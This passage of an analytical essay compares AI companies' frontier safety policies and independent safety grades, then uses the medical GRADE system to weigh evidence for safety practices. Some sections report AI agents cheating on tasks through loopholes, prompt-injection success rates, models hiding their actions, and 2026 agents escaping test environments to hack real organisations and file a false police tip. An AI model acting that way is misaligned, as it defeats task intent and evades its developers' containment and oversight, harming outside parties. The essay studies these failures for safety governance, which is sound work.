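None of the three definitions gives a number for "significant", "meaningful" or "severe", so two teams could apply the same definition to the same model and disagree. The difference in scope may be smaller than the table suggests. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for all four kinds of weapon, so the company's narrower scope in the table reflects the choice of document as much as its practice.

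The companies also respond differently when a model crosses the threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required safeguards that hold up against persistent misuse, and security against criminal groups, terrorists, insiders and less targeted state hacking. OpenAI requires safeguards before release and security controls during development. Google DeepMind recommends level 2 of a security scale from RAND, a research institute. Before an external release, Google DeepMind's reviewers must accept a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

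The three companies' situations don't seem to justify measuring one user by education and another by money, or comparing one model with 2021 and another with a world without generative AI. Their experts seem to have worked on similar problems and settled on different wording. The third premise seems fairly safe here, but the fourth does not. The documents don't show whether the definitions lead to different decisions, let alone which decisions prevent more harm. A single team could begin to find out by applying all three definitions to the same set of models.

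### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on more than their published policies. The Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. It used public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best. The Institute averaged these grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

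The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the previous December, covered eight of the same companies.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
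| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F |

Among the eight companies in both editions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 1.69 to 2.19. The leader's score barely changed, and most of the weaker companies fell further behind. The Future of Life Institute hopes that publishing the grades will put pressure on companies to improve, but only Meta's score rose. This is weak evidence that publication doesn't have that effect, because between editions the Institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and the panel gained a member.

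A low score doesn't always indicate unwarranted variation. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts agreed. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The Institute organised that call, and a company could decline to sign because it disagrees with the policy. Another records whether a company answered the Institute's survey.

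The Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published safety framework. The Future of Life Institute suggests that this may partly reflect China's greater reliance on regulation and government standards than on voluntary commitments. That could reasonably explain the missing documents, but not a lack of tests for extreme risks, because the Institute also found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses such risks. China's system also doesn't explain the score of Mistral, which is based in France and scored lowest of all.

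### What companies do

Wennberg and Gittelsohn counted operations, and they might have found very little variation if they had compared the hospitals' written policies on removing tonsils instead. There is much less evidence of what AI companies do than of what they publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. It didn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Eleven of the twelve policies METR examined include security measures for weights, but outsiders can see almost nothing of what the companies do to protect them.

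Developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an academic index that scores how much companies publish about their main models. In the index's 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 to 40 in a year, though a change in the criteria may explain part of the fall.

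The available evidence on developers' conduct sometimes contradicts their policies. For example, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged Meta's whistleblower policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that bars a person from criticising it. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba didn't match their policies. The reviewers based these judgements partly on disputed allegations, and employees at a company with no reported complaints may be too afraid to make them.

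Developers can also differ in when outside testing happens, even if their policies don't show it. OpenAI has a stronger record on outside testing than most of its competitors, and it was the only company to tell the Institute how that testing relates to its internal use of a model. It disclosed that outside testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Other companies may do better or worse, but they haven't disclosed their timing. Comparisons that rely on voluntary disclosure can therefore make the most open company look the worst.

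Some researchers avoid this problem by testing the models themselves. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which is based on reporting by TechCrunch, the start-up Gray Swan measured how often models cheat by exploiting loopholes to score well on a task without doing it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. In another test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, with attackers succeeding 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

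These differences in behaviour are large, but it isn't clear from the results which practices caused them. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, size, safety training and much else. Google's models also did very well on one test and badly on another, so differences between companies can't be the whole explanation.

Developers can also make the same commitments on paper without changing what they do. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. One of its four voluntary commitments is to have an outside party assess the companies' safety practices. Less than three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had reported that almost none of the nine companies it covered, including five of these six, had a genuinely independent review of their safety tests.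 Signing the accord doesn't show whether that has changed.

### When everyone is equally careless

A search for variation between developers will miss a bad practice that they all share. The usual legal authority for this point is the *T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American ruling about a tugboat. In March 1928 the *Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two barges. Radio forecasts had warned of worsening weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. Other tugs on the route, whose captains had heard the forecasts, took shelter. The tug owners argued that they weren't negligent because the industry did not generally supply radios.

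Judge Learned Hand ruled against them. He accepted that an industry's custom is often a good measure of reasonable care, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He held that courts must ultimately decide what care is due, and that some precautions are so important that leaving them out is inexcusable even if everyone else does the same.

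The facts of the case were less one-sided than this principle suggests. Hand observed that there was no custom about receivers, because some tugs had them and others didn't. Where some owners had thought a radio necessary, he wrote, "they were right, and the others too slack". He based this conclusion partly on the variation, but he also had evidence that radios were cheap and reasonably reliable, and that captains who heard the forecasts would have known to seek shelter. Without that evidence, he could not have ruled out that the owners who bought radios were wasting their money.

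The Future of Life Institute reports that none of nine AI companies had run a *human uplift trial* on the flagship model it examined. In these trials, researchers give some people access to a model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well they do at a dangerous task or a harmless substitute for it. A panel that looked only for differences between companies would overlook this practice. METR notes that Anthropic ran uplift trials on an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they are feasible. The lack of trials on the nine flagship models doesn't show whether they are worth their cost on every new model.

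Companies can also become more alike by lowering their standards. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came too close to certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. If the last company with an unconditional pledge gives it up, the variation disappears and the public is less safe. A count like METR's might not show the change, because a policy still includes a condition for halting development even if that condition is heavily qualified.

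### When differences are useful

Variation can also help developers learn. If no tug had carried a radio, nobody could have compared the tugs that took shelter with the two that didn't. No one yet knows the best way to set a threshold for biological weapons, so it may be helpful that xAI tries a numerical limit while Microsoft uses qualitative levels for their flexibility. A common rule could end such experiments too early.

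But people learn from differences in practice only if someone records them and compares the results. Vermont had hospital records for the whole state, and AI has nothing comparable. Two companies that use different thresholds, keep the details private and never hear of an attack are not running an experiment in any useful sense, and the people who might be harmed haven't agreed to take part in one. A company that defends an unusual practice as an experiment should at least be able to say what result would change its mind and who else will see that result. A panel could encourage this without making practices uniform by asking companies to report the results of different methods in the same form.

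A difference between developers is a reason to review a practice, but a practice may also need review when developers all handle it the same way. The three different biology thresholds are enough to put the topic on a panel's list, but they give the panel no reason to prefer OpenAI's definition to Anthropic's or to average the three.

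## Strength of evidence that a practice works

A panel choosing among the biology thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would need to know which one prevents the most harm and how far it can trust that answer. Medical panels face the same problem with treatments, and many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to address it. More than 25 organisations, including the World Health Organization, had adopted it by the time Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues described it in *GRADE* (2008).

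A panel that uses GRADE first rates the *certainty of evidence*, which is how confident it can be about a treatment's effect. It then decides the *strength of recommendation*, which is how firmly to urge the treatment.

### How a panel rates certainty

The panel first states its question, specifying the patients, the treatment, the alternative it is compared with, and the outcome. It rates the evidence for each outcome separately, because doctors may know a drug's effect on pain well but know almost nothing about its effect on survival.

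Guyatt and colleagues defined four levels of certainty by whether further research would change the estimate. Other users define the four levels by how far the estimate may be from the truth, as in *Optimal Prandial Timing of Insulin Bolus in Youths with Type 1 Diabetes*, a review of diabetes studies.

| Level | What further research would do | How the estimate compares with the true effect |
|---|---|---|
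| High | Very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate | Almost certainly similar |
| Moderate | Likely to affect confidence, and may change the estimate | Probably close |
| Low | Very likely to affect confidence, and likely to change the estimate | May differ markedly |
| Very low | Any estimate is very uncertain | Probably differs markedly |

In GRADE, randomised trials start at high certainty. Chance decides who gets the treatment, so a difference between the groups at the end probably comes from the treatment. Observational studies, which compare people who happened to get the treatment with people who didn't, start at low certainty. The treated people may have been healthier to begin with, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they measured. A *case series* follows only treated people, so raters almost always move it down to very low for lack of a comparison group,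 as Guyatt, Wang and colleagues explain in *Core GRADE 4* (2025).

A panel can then take off one or two levels for each of five problems, according to BMJ Best Practice, a reference service for doctors:

- *Risk of bias* comes from flaws in how researchers ran a study, for example if the people who judged the results knew which patients had taken the drug.
- *Inconsistency* means that studies have very different results and nobody can explain why.
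- *Indirectness* is a mismatch between the question and the study. The patients may have been younger, the device may have been an older version, or the researchers may have measured something other than the outcome that matters.
- *Imprecision* means that the study had so few patients or events that its result fits very different effects.
- *Publication bias* arises when studies are missing, usually ones with disappointing results.

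Publication bias can be severe. Guyatt and colleagues describe 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency considered 38 positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor who relied on journals would have seen 48 favourable trials and 3 unfavourable ones. The same could easily happen in AI safety, because companies test their own models and mostly decide which results to publish.

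A panel may also raise its rating of observational evidence by one level if one group's risk is more than twice or less than half the other's, and by two levels if it is more than five times or less than a fifth. Hidden differences between the groups seldom produce a gap this large. For example, the odds of sudden infant death are about 4.5 times as high for babies who sleep on their fronts, which justifies one extra level.

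A panel may also raise its rating of the evidence by one level if larger doses have larger effects, but this pattern can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee. The cause turned out to be smoking, and heavy smokers also drank the most coffee.

Rating evidence takes judgment, and BMJ Best Practice accepts that two people could reasonably rate the same evidence differently. Both must give their reasons under the same headings, so a reader can find where they disagree.

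### Strong evidence without firm advice

Good evidence doesn't justify firm advice if informed patients want different things, as with the operation for urinary symptoms. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of long-term warfarin, which lowers the risk of another blood clot but raises the risk of bleeding. They conclude that a panel should recommend it only weakly, despite high-quality trials. Recommendations in GRADE are either strong or weak, and weak ones roughly cover both guidelines and options on the three-grade scale.

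A filter on an AI model would create the same kind of conflict if careful experiments showed that it blocks 95 percent of requests for help with fraud but also refuses 5 percent of ordinary questions from bank staff who investigate fraud. GRADE also permits strong recommendations based on weak evidence in some circumstances.

### Experiments on models

In principle, an experiment on an AI model can isolate a cause as well as a randomised trial can. A developer can send the same 10,000 requests to a model with a safeguard on and then with it off. If 40 percent of the answers are harmful without the safeguard and 2 percent are harmful with it, the safeguard almost certainly caused the drop. The experiment might take a day and needs no human participants.

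It is much harder to show that a practice reduces harm than to show that it reduces harmful answers, and tests of the answers can also mislead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on safety testing warns that small changes in wording can greatly change a model's results. For example, a model may respond differently to a question about an explosive device and one about homemade fireworks. Attackers can reword a request until one version works, so a test with fixed wording may overstate how well a safeguard protects. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well from memory.

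The Forum recommends testing many versions of each request and keeping some of the test questions secret. These precautions are sensible, but the Forum based them on interviews and workshops with experts at its member companies, and it acknowledges that there is little scientific consensus to draw on. The recommendations therefore show what people in the industry agree on, but not whether the precautions make tests more accurate.

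Even a perfect test of this kind measures only the share of answers that are harmful, not how many people are injured. That share is a surrogate outcome, which medical researchers have learned to treat with caution.

### The drugs that corrected heartbeats

Sudden death among heart attack survivors was a serious problem in Europe and the United States from the 1970s. Survivors whose hearts produced many extra beats were more likely to die this way, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. Doctors had no verified evidence that the drugs prevented sudden death, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*. The FDA licensed two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they reduced irregular heartbeats.

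The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the extra beats helped patients live longer. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, the researchers enrolled 1,498 people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and whose hearts produced at least six extra beats an hour. They gave 755 people one of the two drugs and 743 a placebo.

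After an average of ten months, 63 people on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 on the placebo (3.5 percent) had died, according to the final analysis reported in Journal Watch (1991). That is about five extra deaths for every 100 people treated. The researchers had stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths.

The extra beats were a warning sign, and the drugs suppressed them. If the beats had only been a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would not have changed survival. Since deaths rose, the drugs must also have done harm in some other way, which the investigators could not explain. Fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, according to the abstract reproduced in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991). Doctors who watched for milder problems as an early warning would have missed the danger.

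A safeguard on an AI model could fail in similar ways. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, and its score on a refusal test improves. The model may have learned to recognise only the kind of wording used in the test. Or the score may be accurate, but the model refuses so many harmless questions that users move to a rival model with no safeguards, which could leave the public worse off.

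*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* contrasts two lessons that philosophers have drawn from the drugs' failure. Howick presents the usual one, that trial statistics are a better guide than reasoning about how a treatment ought to work. Holman puts much of the blame on the drug companies' financial interests, and argues that the case doesn't show statistics to be superior. AI developers should probably worry about both problems, because they reason from plausible mechanisms and have a commercial interest in the result.

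CAST doesn't show that every surrogate is useless. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the trial's result to patients with heart conditions it hadn't studied. Under GRADE, how far a panel lowers its rating of the evidence depends on how likely the real outcome is to follow the surrogate. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) give the example of kidney patients at risk of broken bones. Measures of calcium and phosphate in the body are so distantly related to fractures that a panel would lower the rating by two levels. Bone density may be a better predictor, so the panel may lower it by only one.

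### Novices in a laboratory

Tests for dangerous biological capabilities often consist of written questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied whether models that do well on such questions also help beginners with real laboratory work.

Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, without instructors or written procedures, and had to work out which materials to use.

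The tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
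| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 1.28 |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome, but the trial was too small to rule out a large one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates with AI to without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting beginners' success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so a few more successes in either group would have changed the result considerably. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

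Other results suggest AI helped somewhat. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the AI group's advantage in growing cells was statistically significant. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, though, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance.

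The models do better than experts on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why they helped participants so little in the laboratory. Beginners may not notice when an answer is wrong, and the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences. Some skills are easier to learn by watching someone, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Many participants may also have used the models badly. They had only four hours of AI training, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

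A high score on a written test is weak evidence that a model would enable a beginner to carry out a procedure. A low score may be more informative, since a model that can't answer questions about the procedure probably can't guide anyone through it. But this holds only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best answers.

The trial weakens the case for capability tests less than CAST weakened the case for the heart drugs. CAST tested the treatment itself and found that it killed people. Hong and colleagues tested whether models help beginners, not whether testing models prevents harm. If written tests exaggerate the danger from beginners, companies will probably add safeguards they don't need, which is wasteful but a different kind of mistake from giving patients drugs that kill them.

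It would be a more serious mistake to remove safeguards because of this trial. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case. AI might help a trained biologist more, because a biologist can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. In other ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be in reality, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

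The models in the trial are also out of date. Medicine has had to discard good evidence for a similar reason. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The virus then changed, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised the new variants much less well. Although the original trials had been sound, the panel came to treat them as very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs, as Guyatt and colleagues describe. The trial by Hong and colleagues remains good evidence about the models of mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence about their successors.

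### Incident reports

Incident reports, like case series in medicine, have no comparison group. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal shows that an OpenAI agent can get into a government system. Finding out whether another safeguard would have stopped the agent would require a comparison with the same agent under that safeguard.

Reports without a comparison group can still be strong evidence that a practice causes a harm if that harm almost never happens on its own. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 went to hospital with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. These problems are so rare in a typical month without a colonoscopy that the examination must have caused nearly all of them.

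Break-ins by AI agents during safety tests are similar, since they can't happen without an agent. If developers reported every break-in and the total number of test runs, outsiders could calculate how often break-ins happen. They would need the total because ten break-ins could come from a hundred runs or a million. Fraud is harder to study this way because people also commit it without AI.

Some effects are so obvious that nobody needs a formal study. Doctors give adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction because patients get better quickly and would otherwise do very badly. Switching off an agent in the middle of an attack may be similar. But that would show only that the switch works, and a developer also has to notice the attack in time to use it.

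### What experts agree on

Much of the early support for common AI safety practices came from expert opinion. *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported the views of 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, out of 92 who were sent a questionnaire. The questionnaire listed 50 things that "AGI labs" should do, meaning mainly companies that aim to build AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work.

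For seven practices, 98 percent of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed:

- assessing risks before release
- testing for dangerous capabilities
- restricting how people can use powerful models
- commissioning outside audits of models
- hiring outside teams to attack models and find their weaknesses
- monitoring how people use released models
- reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it

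The results include another 98 percent figure that is easy to confuse with this one. It is the share of statements, 49 out of 50, that most respondents agreed with. On average, 85.2 percent of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6 percent disagreed.

This was remarkable agreement for a young field, but the question was what companies *should* do, not whether the practices work. Someone may support testing because it is cheap, or because developers would otherwise know even less about their models, while doubting that it prevents much harm. Some statements were also hard to reject because their wording assumed the measures would be suitable. One proposed "appropriate" safety restrictions, and another proposed "adequate" measures against espionage.

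The 51 answers are also not 51 independent observations. Schuett and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, and many of these people had probably read the same research. Of the 33 participants who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. People from AI companies agreed more strongly on average than academics did, scoring 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. The scores don't show whether this was because they understood the technology better or because they were endorsing what their employers already did.

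Medical experts have agreed on bad advice before. For a decade, organisations recommended that doctors encourage women to take hormone replacement therapy after the menopause, largely because they believed it protected the heart. Randomised trials later showed that it didn't and might increase the risk of heart problems. Guyatt and colleagues think that rating the early evidence properly would have tempered the advice. They object to treating expert opinion as a separate category of evidence, because every kind of evidence needs expert judgement to interpret it. Experts' reports of their own experience count as very low-certainty evidence.

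Experts may still know of good evidence. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of recommendations that panels had labelled as expert opinion. Most of these recommendations rested on indirect evidence that the panels had not identified as such. A panel on AI safety should therefore ask experts why they believe a practice works and rate the evidence they offer. A survey like the 2023 one can help the panel decide which practices to look at first.

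Experts can also predict the size of an effect, and a trial can test their predictions. In a companion study to the laboratory trial, subject specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) estimated how many beginners would complete the core tasks. They expected 12 percent to succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. Hong and colleagues report that the actual figures were 6.6 percent without AI and 5.2 percent with it. The forecasters overestimated both groups, and the advantage they expected from AI did not appear. This is a reason not to treat such forecasts as a substitute for trials, although a single small trial can't show that the forecasters were wrong about AI's effect.

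### A rating for dangerous-capability testing

Testing for dangerous capabilities was one of the seven practices with 98 percent support. The author uses GRADE below to rate the evidence behind it, and another rater could reasonably disagree with parts of the rating.

The question is whether fewer biological attacks occur when companies that build the most capable models test each one before release, and add safeguards if the results are worrying, than when they release models untested. The relevant outcome is attacks prevented, not test scores.

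| Factor | Judgement | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | No known study compares attacks with and without testing. The evidence consists mainly of companies' accounts of their own models. | Low |
| Risk of bias | There is no comparison group, and companies mostly assess their own work. | Down one, to very low |
| Inconsistency | There are no estimates of attacks prevented, so there is nothing to compare. | None |
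| Indirectness | Test scores stand in for success in a laboratory, which stands in for an attack. | Serious enough to cost two levels |
| Imprecision | Nobody has a usable estimate of how many attacks testing prevents. | Serious enough to cost two levels |
| Publication bias | Companies hold most of the results and choose which to publish. | Serious enough to cost one level |
| Reasons to rate up | Nobody has shown a large effect, or a larger effect from more testing. | None |
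| **Final rating** | | **Very low** |

The rating reaches its lowest level at the second row, so the later problems can't lower it further. They still matter, because fixing only the first problem wouldn't raise the rating.

A rater could argue that the evidence from the laboratory trial should start at high because the trial was randomised. It was also well run, with registered plans and assessors who didn't know which group participants were in. But it studied access to models rather than the testing of them, it measured laboratory success rather than attacks, and its models are now old. These limits justify lowering the rating two levels for indirectness, and the very wide confidence interval justifies lowering it two more for imprecision, so the rating is again very low.

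This rating doesn't mean that testing fails to prevent attacks. It means that the evidence can't show how many it prevents, if any.

The certainty is higher for a more modest outcome, whether a developer learns what its model can answer, which experiments on models measure directly. Moderate seems a fair rating, one level below high, because results can change with the wording of the questions. Testing doesn't itself make a model safer, so its benefit depends on how well the results predict danger and on what the developer does about them.

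Better evidence on prediction would require a much larger trial. If AI doubled beginners' success on the core tasks from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial would need about 350 people in each group, by a standard approximation, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the increase with a one-sided test. That is more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and the models could be out of date before anyone published the results.

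Researchers could instead run a few large trials, each comparing several models with very different scores on written tests. If beginners did better with the higher-scoring models, developers could rely on the written tests with more confidence between trials, though they would have to keep checking that the relationship held for newer models. If the scores didn't predict success, developers would need a different test.

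## Strong recommendations on weak evidence

The evidence that dangerous-capability testing prevents biological attacks is very weak, and waiting may not improve it much. Suppose ten companies each have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster in any year, and five of them adopt a practice that halves their risk. By a standard approximation, researchers would need to observe about 65 disasters to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and observing that many would take about 870 years at these rates.

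Nobody would accept 65 disasters to get a good study. But a panel that ignored the weakness of the evidence could end up insisting on practices that do nothing. GRADE, the medical system for rating evidence, offers a partial solution. Panels that use it normally make only weak recommendations when certainty is low, but they can make exceptions.

### Five exceptions

*GRADE guidelines* (Andrews et al., 2013) describes five situations in which a panel may reasonably make a strong recommendation based on low or very low certainty evidence.

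| Situation | What the panel knows | Strong recommendation | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening condition | The patient is likely to die without treatment, and weak evidence suggests that treatment helps | For the treatment | Reversing the effect of warfarin in a patient who is bleeding into the brain |
| Doubtful benefit, known harm | Weak evidence suggests a benefit, but strong evidence shows harm or a very high cost | Against the treatment | Scanning healthy people from head to toe for cancer |
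| Similar benefit, one safer | Weak evidence suggests that two treatments work equally well, and strong evidence shows that one does less harm | For the safer treatment | Antibiotics instead of surgery or radiation for an early stomach lymphoma linked to a bacterium |
| Similar benefit, one suspect | Strong evidence shows that two treatments work equally well, and weak evidence suggests that one does harm | Against the suspect treatment | Avoiding ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, in pregnancy |
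| Possible catastrophe | Strong evidence shows a modest benefit, and weak evidence suggests a risk of catastrophic harm | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men who have prostate cancer or are at risk of it |

In each exception, the panel is confident about at least one important fact. For example, doctors may not know how well a drug reverses warfarin, but they know what usually happens to a patient whose brain keeps bleeding. None of the exceptions covers decisions where the danger, the benefit and the cost are all uncertain.

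The life-threatening condition applies to an AI emergency that has already begun. If an agent is breaking into a hospital's computers, its developer should shut it down without waiting for a study of shutdown methods. The condition doesn't apply to routine testing before a release, because nobody knows whether skipping the test would lead to an attack.

The possible catastrophe case applies only when the panel has good evidence that people would give up no more than a modest benefit, so it covers less of AI safety than its name suggests. Blocking one dangerous ability may meet that condition. Few customers need a chatbot to explain how to grow a lethal virus, so a company loses little by blocking those answers. It is much harder to show that a whole new model offers only modest benefits, especially if the model might also speed up medical research.

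This exception also supports advice against a risky action, which is different from advice for a particular safeguard. A panel could use it to argue that companies shouldn't release a model with a certain ability. If the panel wanted to allow release after a test, it would still need some reason to think the test makes release safer.

Two of the exceptions involve a choice between similar options, and they may be useful for AI. Suppose a company can measure a model's hacking skills either on a closed network or on machines connected to the internet. If weak evidence suggests that both tests reveal about the same skills, the panel can firmly recommend the closed network because it is clearly safer for outsiders. Or suppose two training methods produce equally capable models, but a few experiments suggest that one teaches models to hide what they are doing. The panel could advise against that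 method before anyone confirmed the suspicion.

A panel can also strongly recommend against a practice when its benefit is doubtful and its cost is known. For example, requiring a person to read every line an agent writes would be extremely expensive, and nobody knows how many escapes tired readers would catch. A panel should firmly reject such a rule unless better evidence appears.

### How WHO panels used strong recommendations

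Medical panels have applied these exceptions very broadly. In *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence in effect estimates* (2014), Paul Alexander and colleagues examined guidelines that the organisation approved between 2007 and 2012 and that used GRADE. The panels made 456 recommendations, 289 of them strong. Of the strong recommendations, 55 percent were based on evidence of low certainty (95) or very low certainty (65).

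In a follow-up, Alexander and colleagues asked whether each of those 160 recommendations fitted one of the five situations:

| Judgement | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted one of the five situations | 25 | 16% |
| The evidence was better than the panel had rated it | 33 | 21% |
| Was really a good practice statement | 29 | 18% |
| Should have been weak | 73 | 46% |

Nearly half of the 160 recommendations, 73 in all, should therefore have been weak. In 33 of the 135 recommendations outside the five situations, the panel's mistake was to underrate good evidence, so the 135 were not all bad advice. The reviewers were applying GRADE's rules, which some of them had helped to write. A panel member who rejected those rules might defend many of the 73.

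In interviews, some members of WHO panels said they worried that governments and funders would ignore a weak recommendation. Others had long experience with a treatment and trusted it more than the studies alone would justify. Both motives could easily affect an AI panel. A safety specialist who has watched companies weaken voluntary pledges has good reason to fear that they will treat a weak recommendation as permission to do nothing. But if a panel labels every recommendation strong, companies can't tell which ones have good evidence behind them.

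### Advice that needs no trial

A *good practice statement* is advice so clearly right that reviewing the evidence would waste a panel's time. For example, surgeons should check that they have the right patient. A trial in which half the surgeons skipped this check would be unnecessary, and no ethics committee would approve it. Panels don't rate the certainty of the evidence for good practice statements.

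This makes them tempting. In *Guideline panels should seldom make good practice statements* (2016), Guyatt, Alonso-Coello and colleagues warn that panels use them too often, and they give conditions that a statement should meet:

- The advice is necessary, because people might otherwise fail to follow it.
- It clearly does much more good than harm, once the panel has considered all the important consequences.
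- Collecting and summarising the evidence would be a poor use of the panel's time.
- The panel explains how indirect evidence, such as what doctors already know about the body, supports the advice.
- The advice is clear and specific enough to act on.

A quick way to check whether a recommendation needs evidence is to state its opposite. "Surgeons need not check who the patient is" is absurd, but "Doctors need not see the patient every three months" could be right, because visits every six months might work just as well and cost half as much. A panel that starts with the duty to follow up patients can end up writing a three-month rule without noticing that it now needs evidence.

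The check can fail when a mistaken belief makes the opposite sound absurd. Doctors who believed that hormone replacement therapy protected the heart, for example, might have found withholding it absurd. Claims about a drug's effect on disease therefore need evidence even if the opposite sounds ridiculous. The check works better for duties such as keeping records or telling people about harm done to them.

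### Agents that left their tests

This kind of precaution failed in practice in 2026. According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments over the summer and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought there could have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

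The four named companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or testing between July and October, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga. The executive's own tally was probably over 80, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party.

Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on operational failures and faults in the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. A misunderstanding with a testing partner left machines connected to the live internet while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The companies were also slow to find or report some incidents. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that a model had sent a false tip to the police, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the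 break-in at the country's Medicare portal.

Like other reports without a comparison group, these show that developers' containment can fail but not which repair would work.

### The agencies' ten practices

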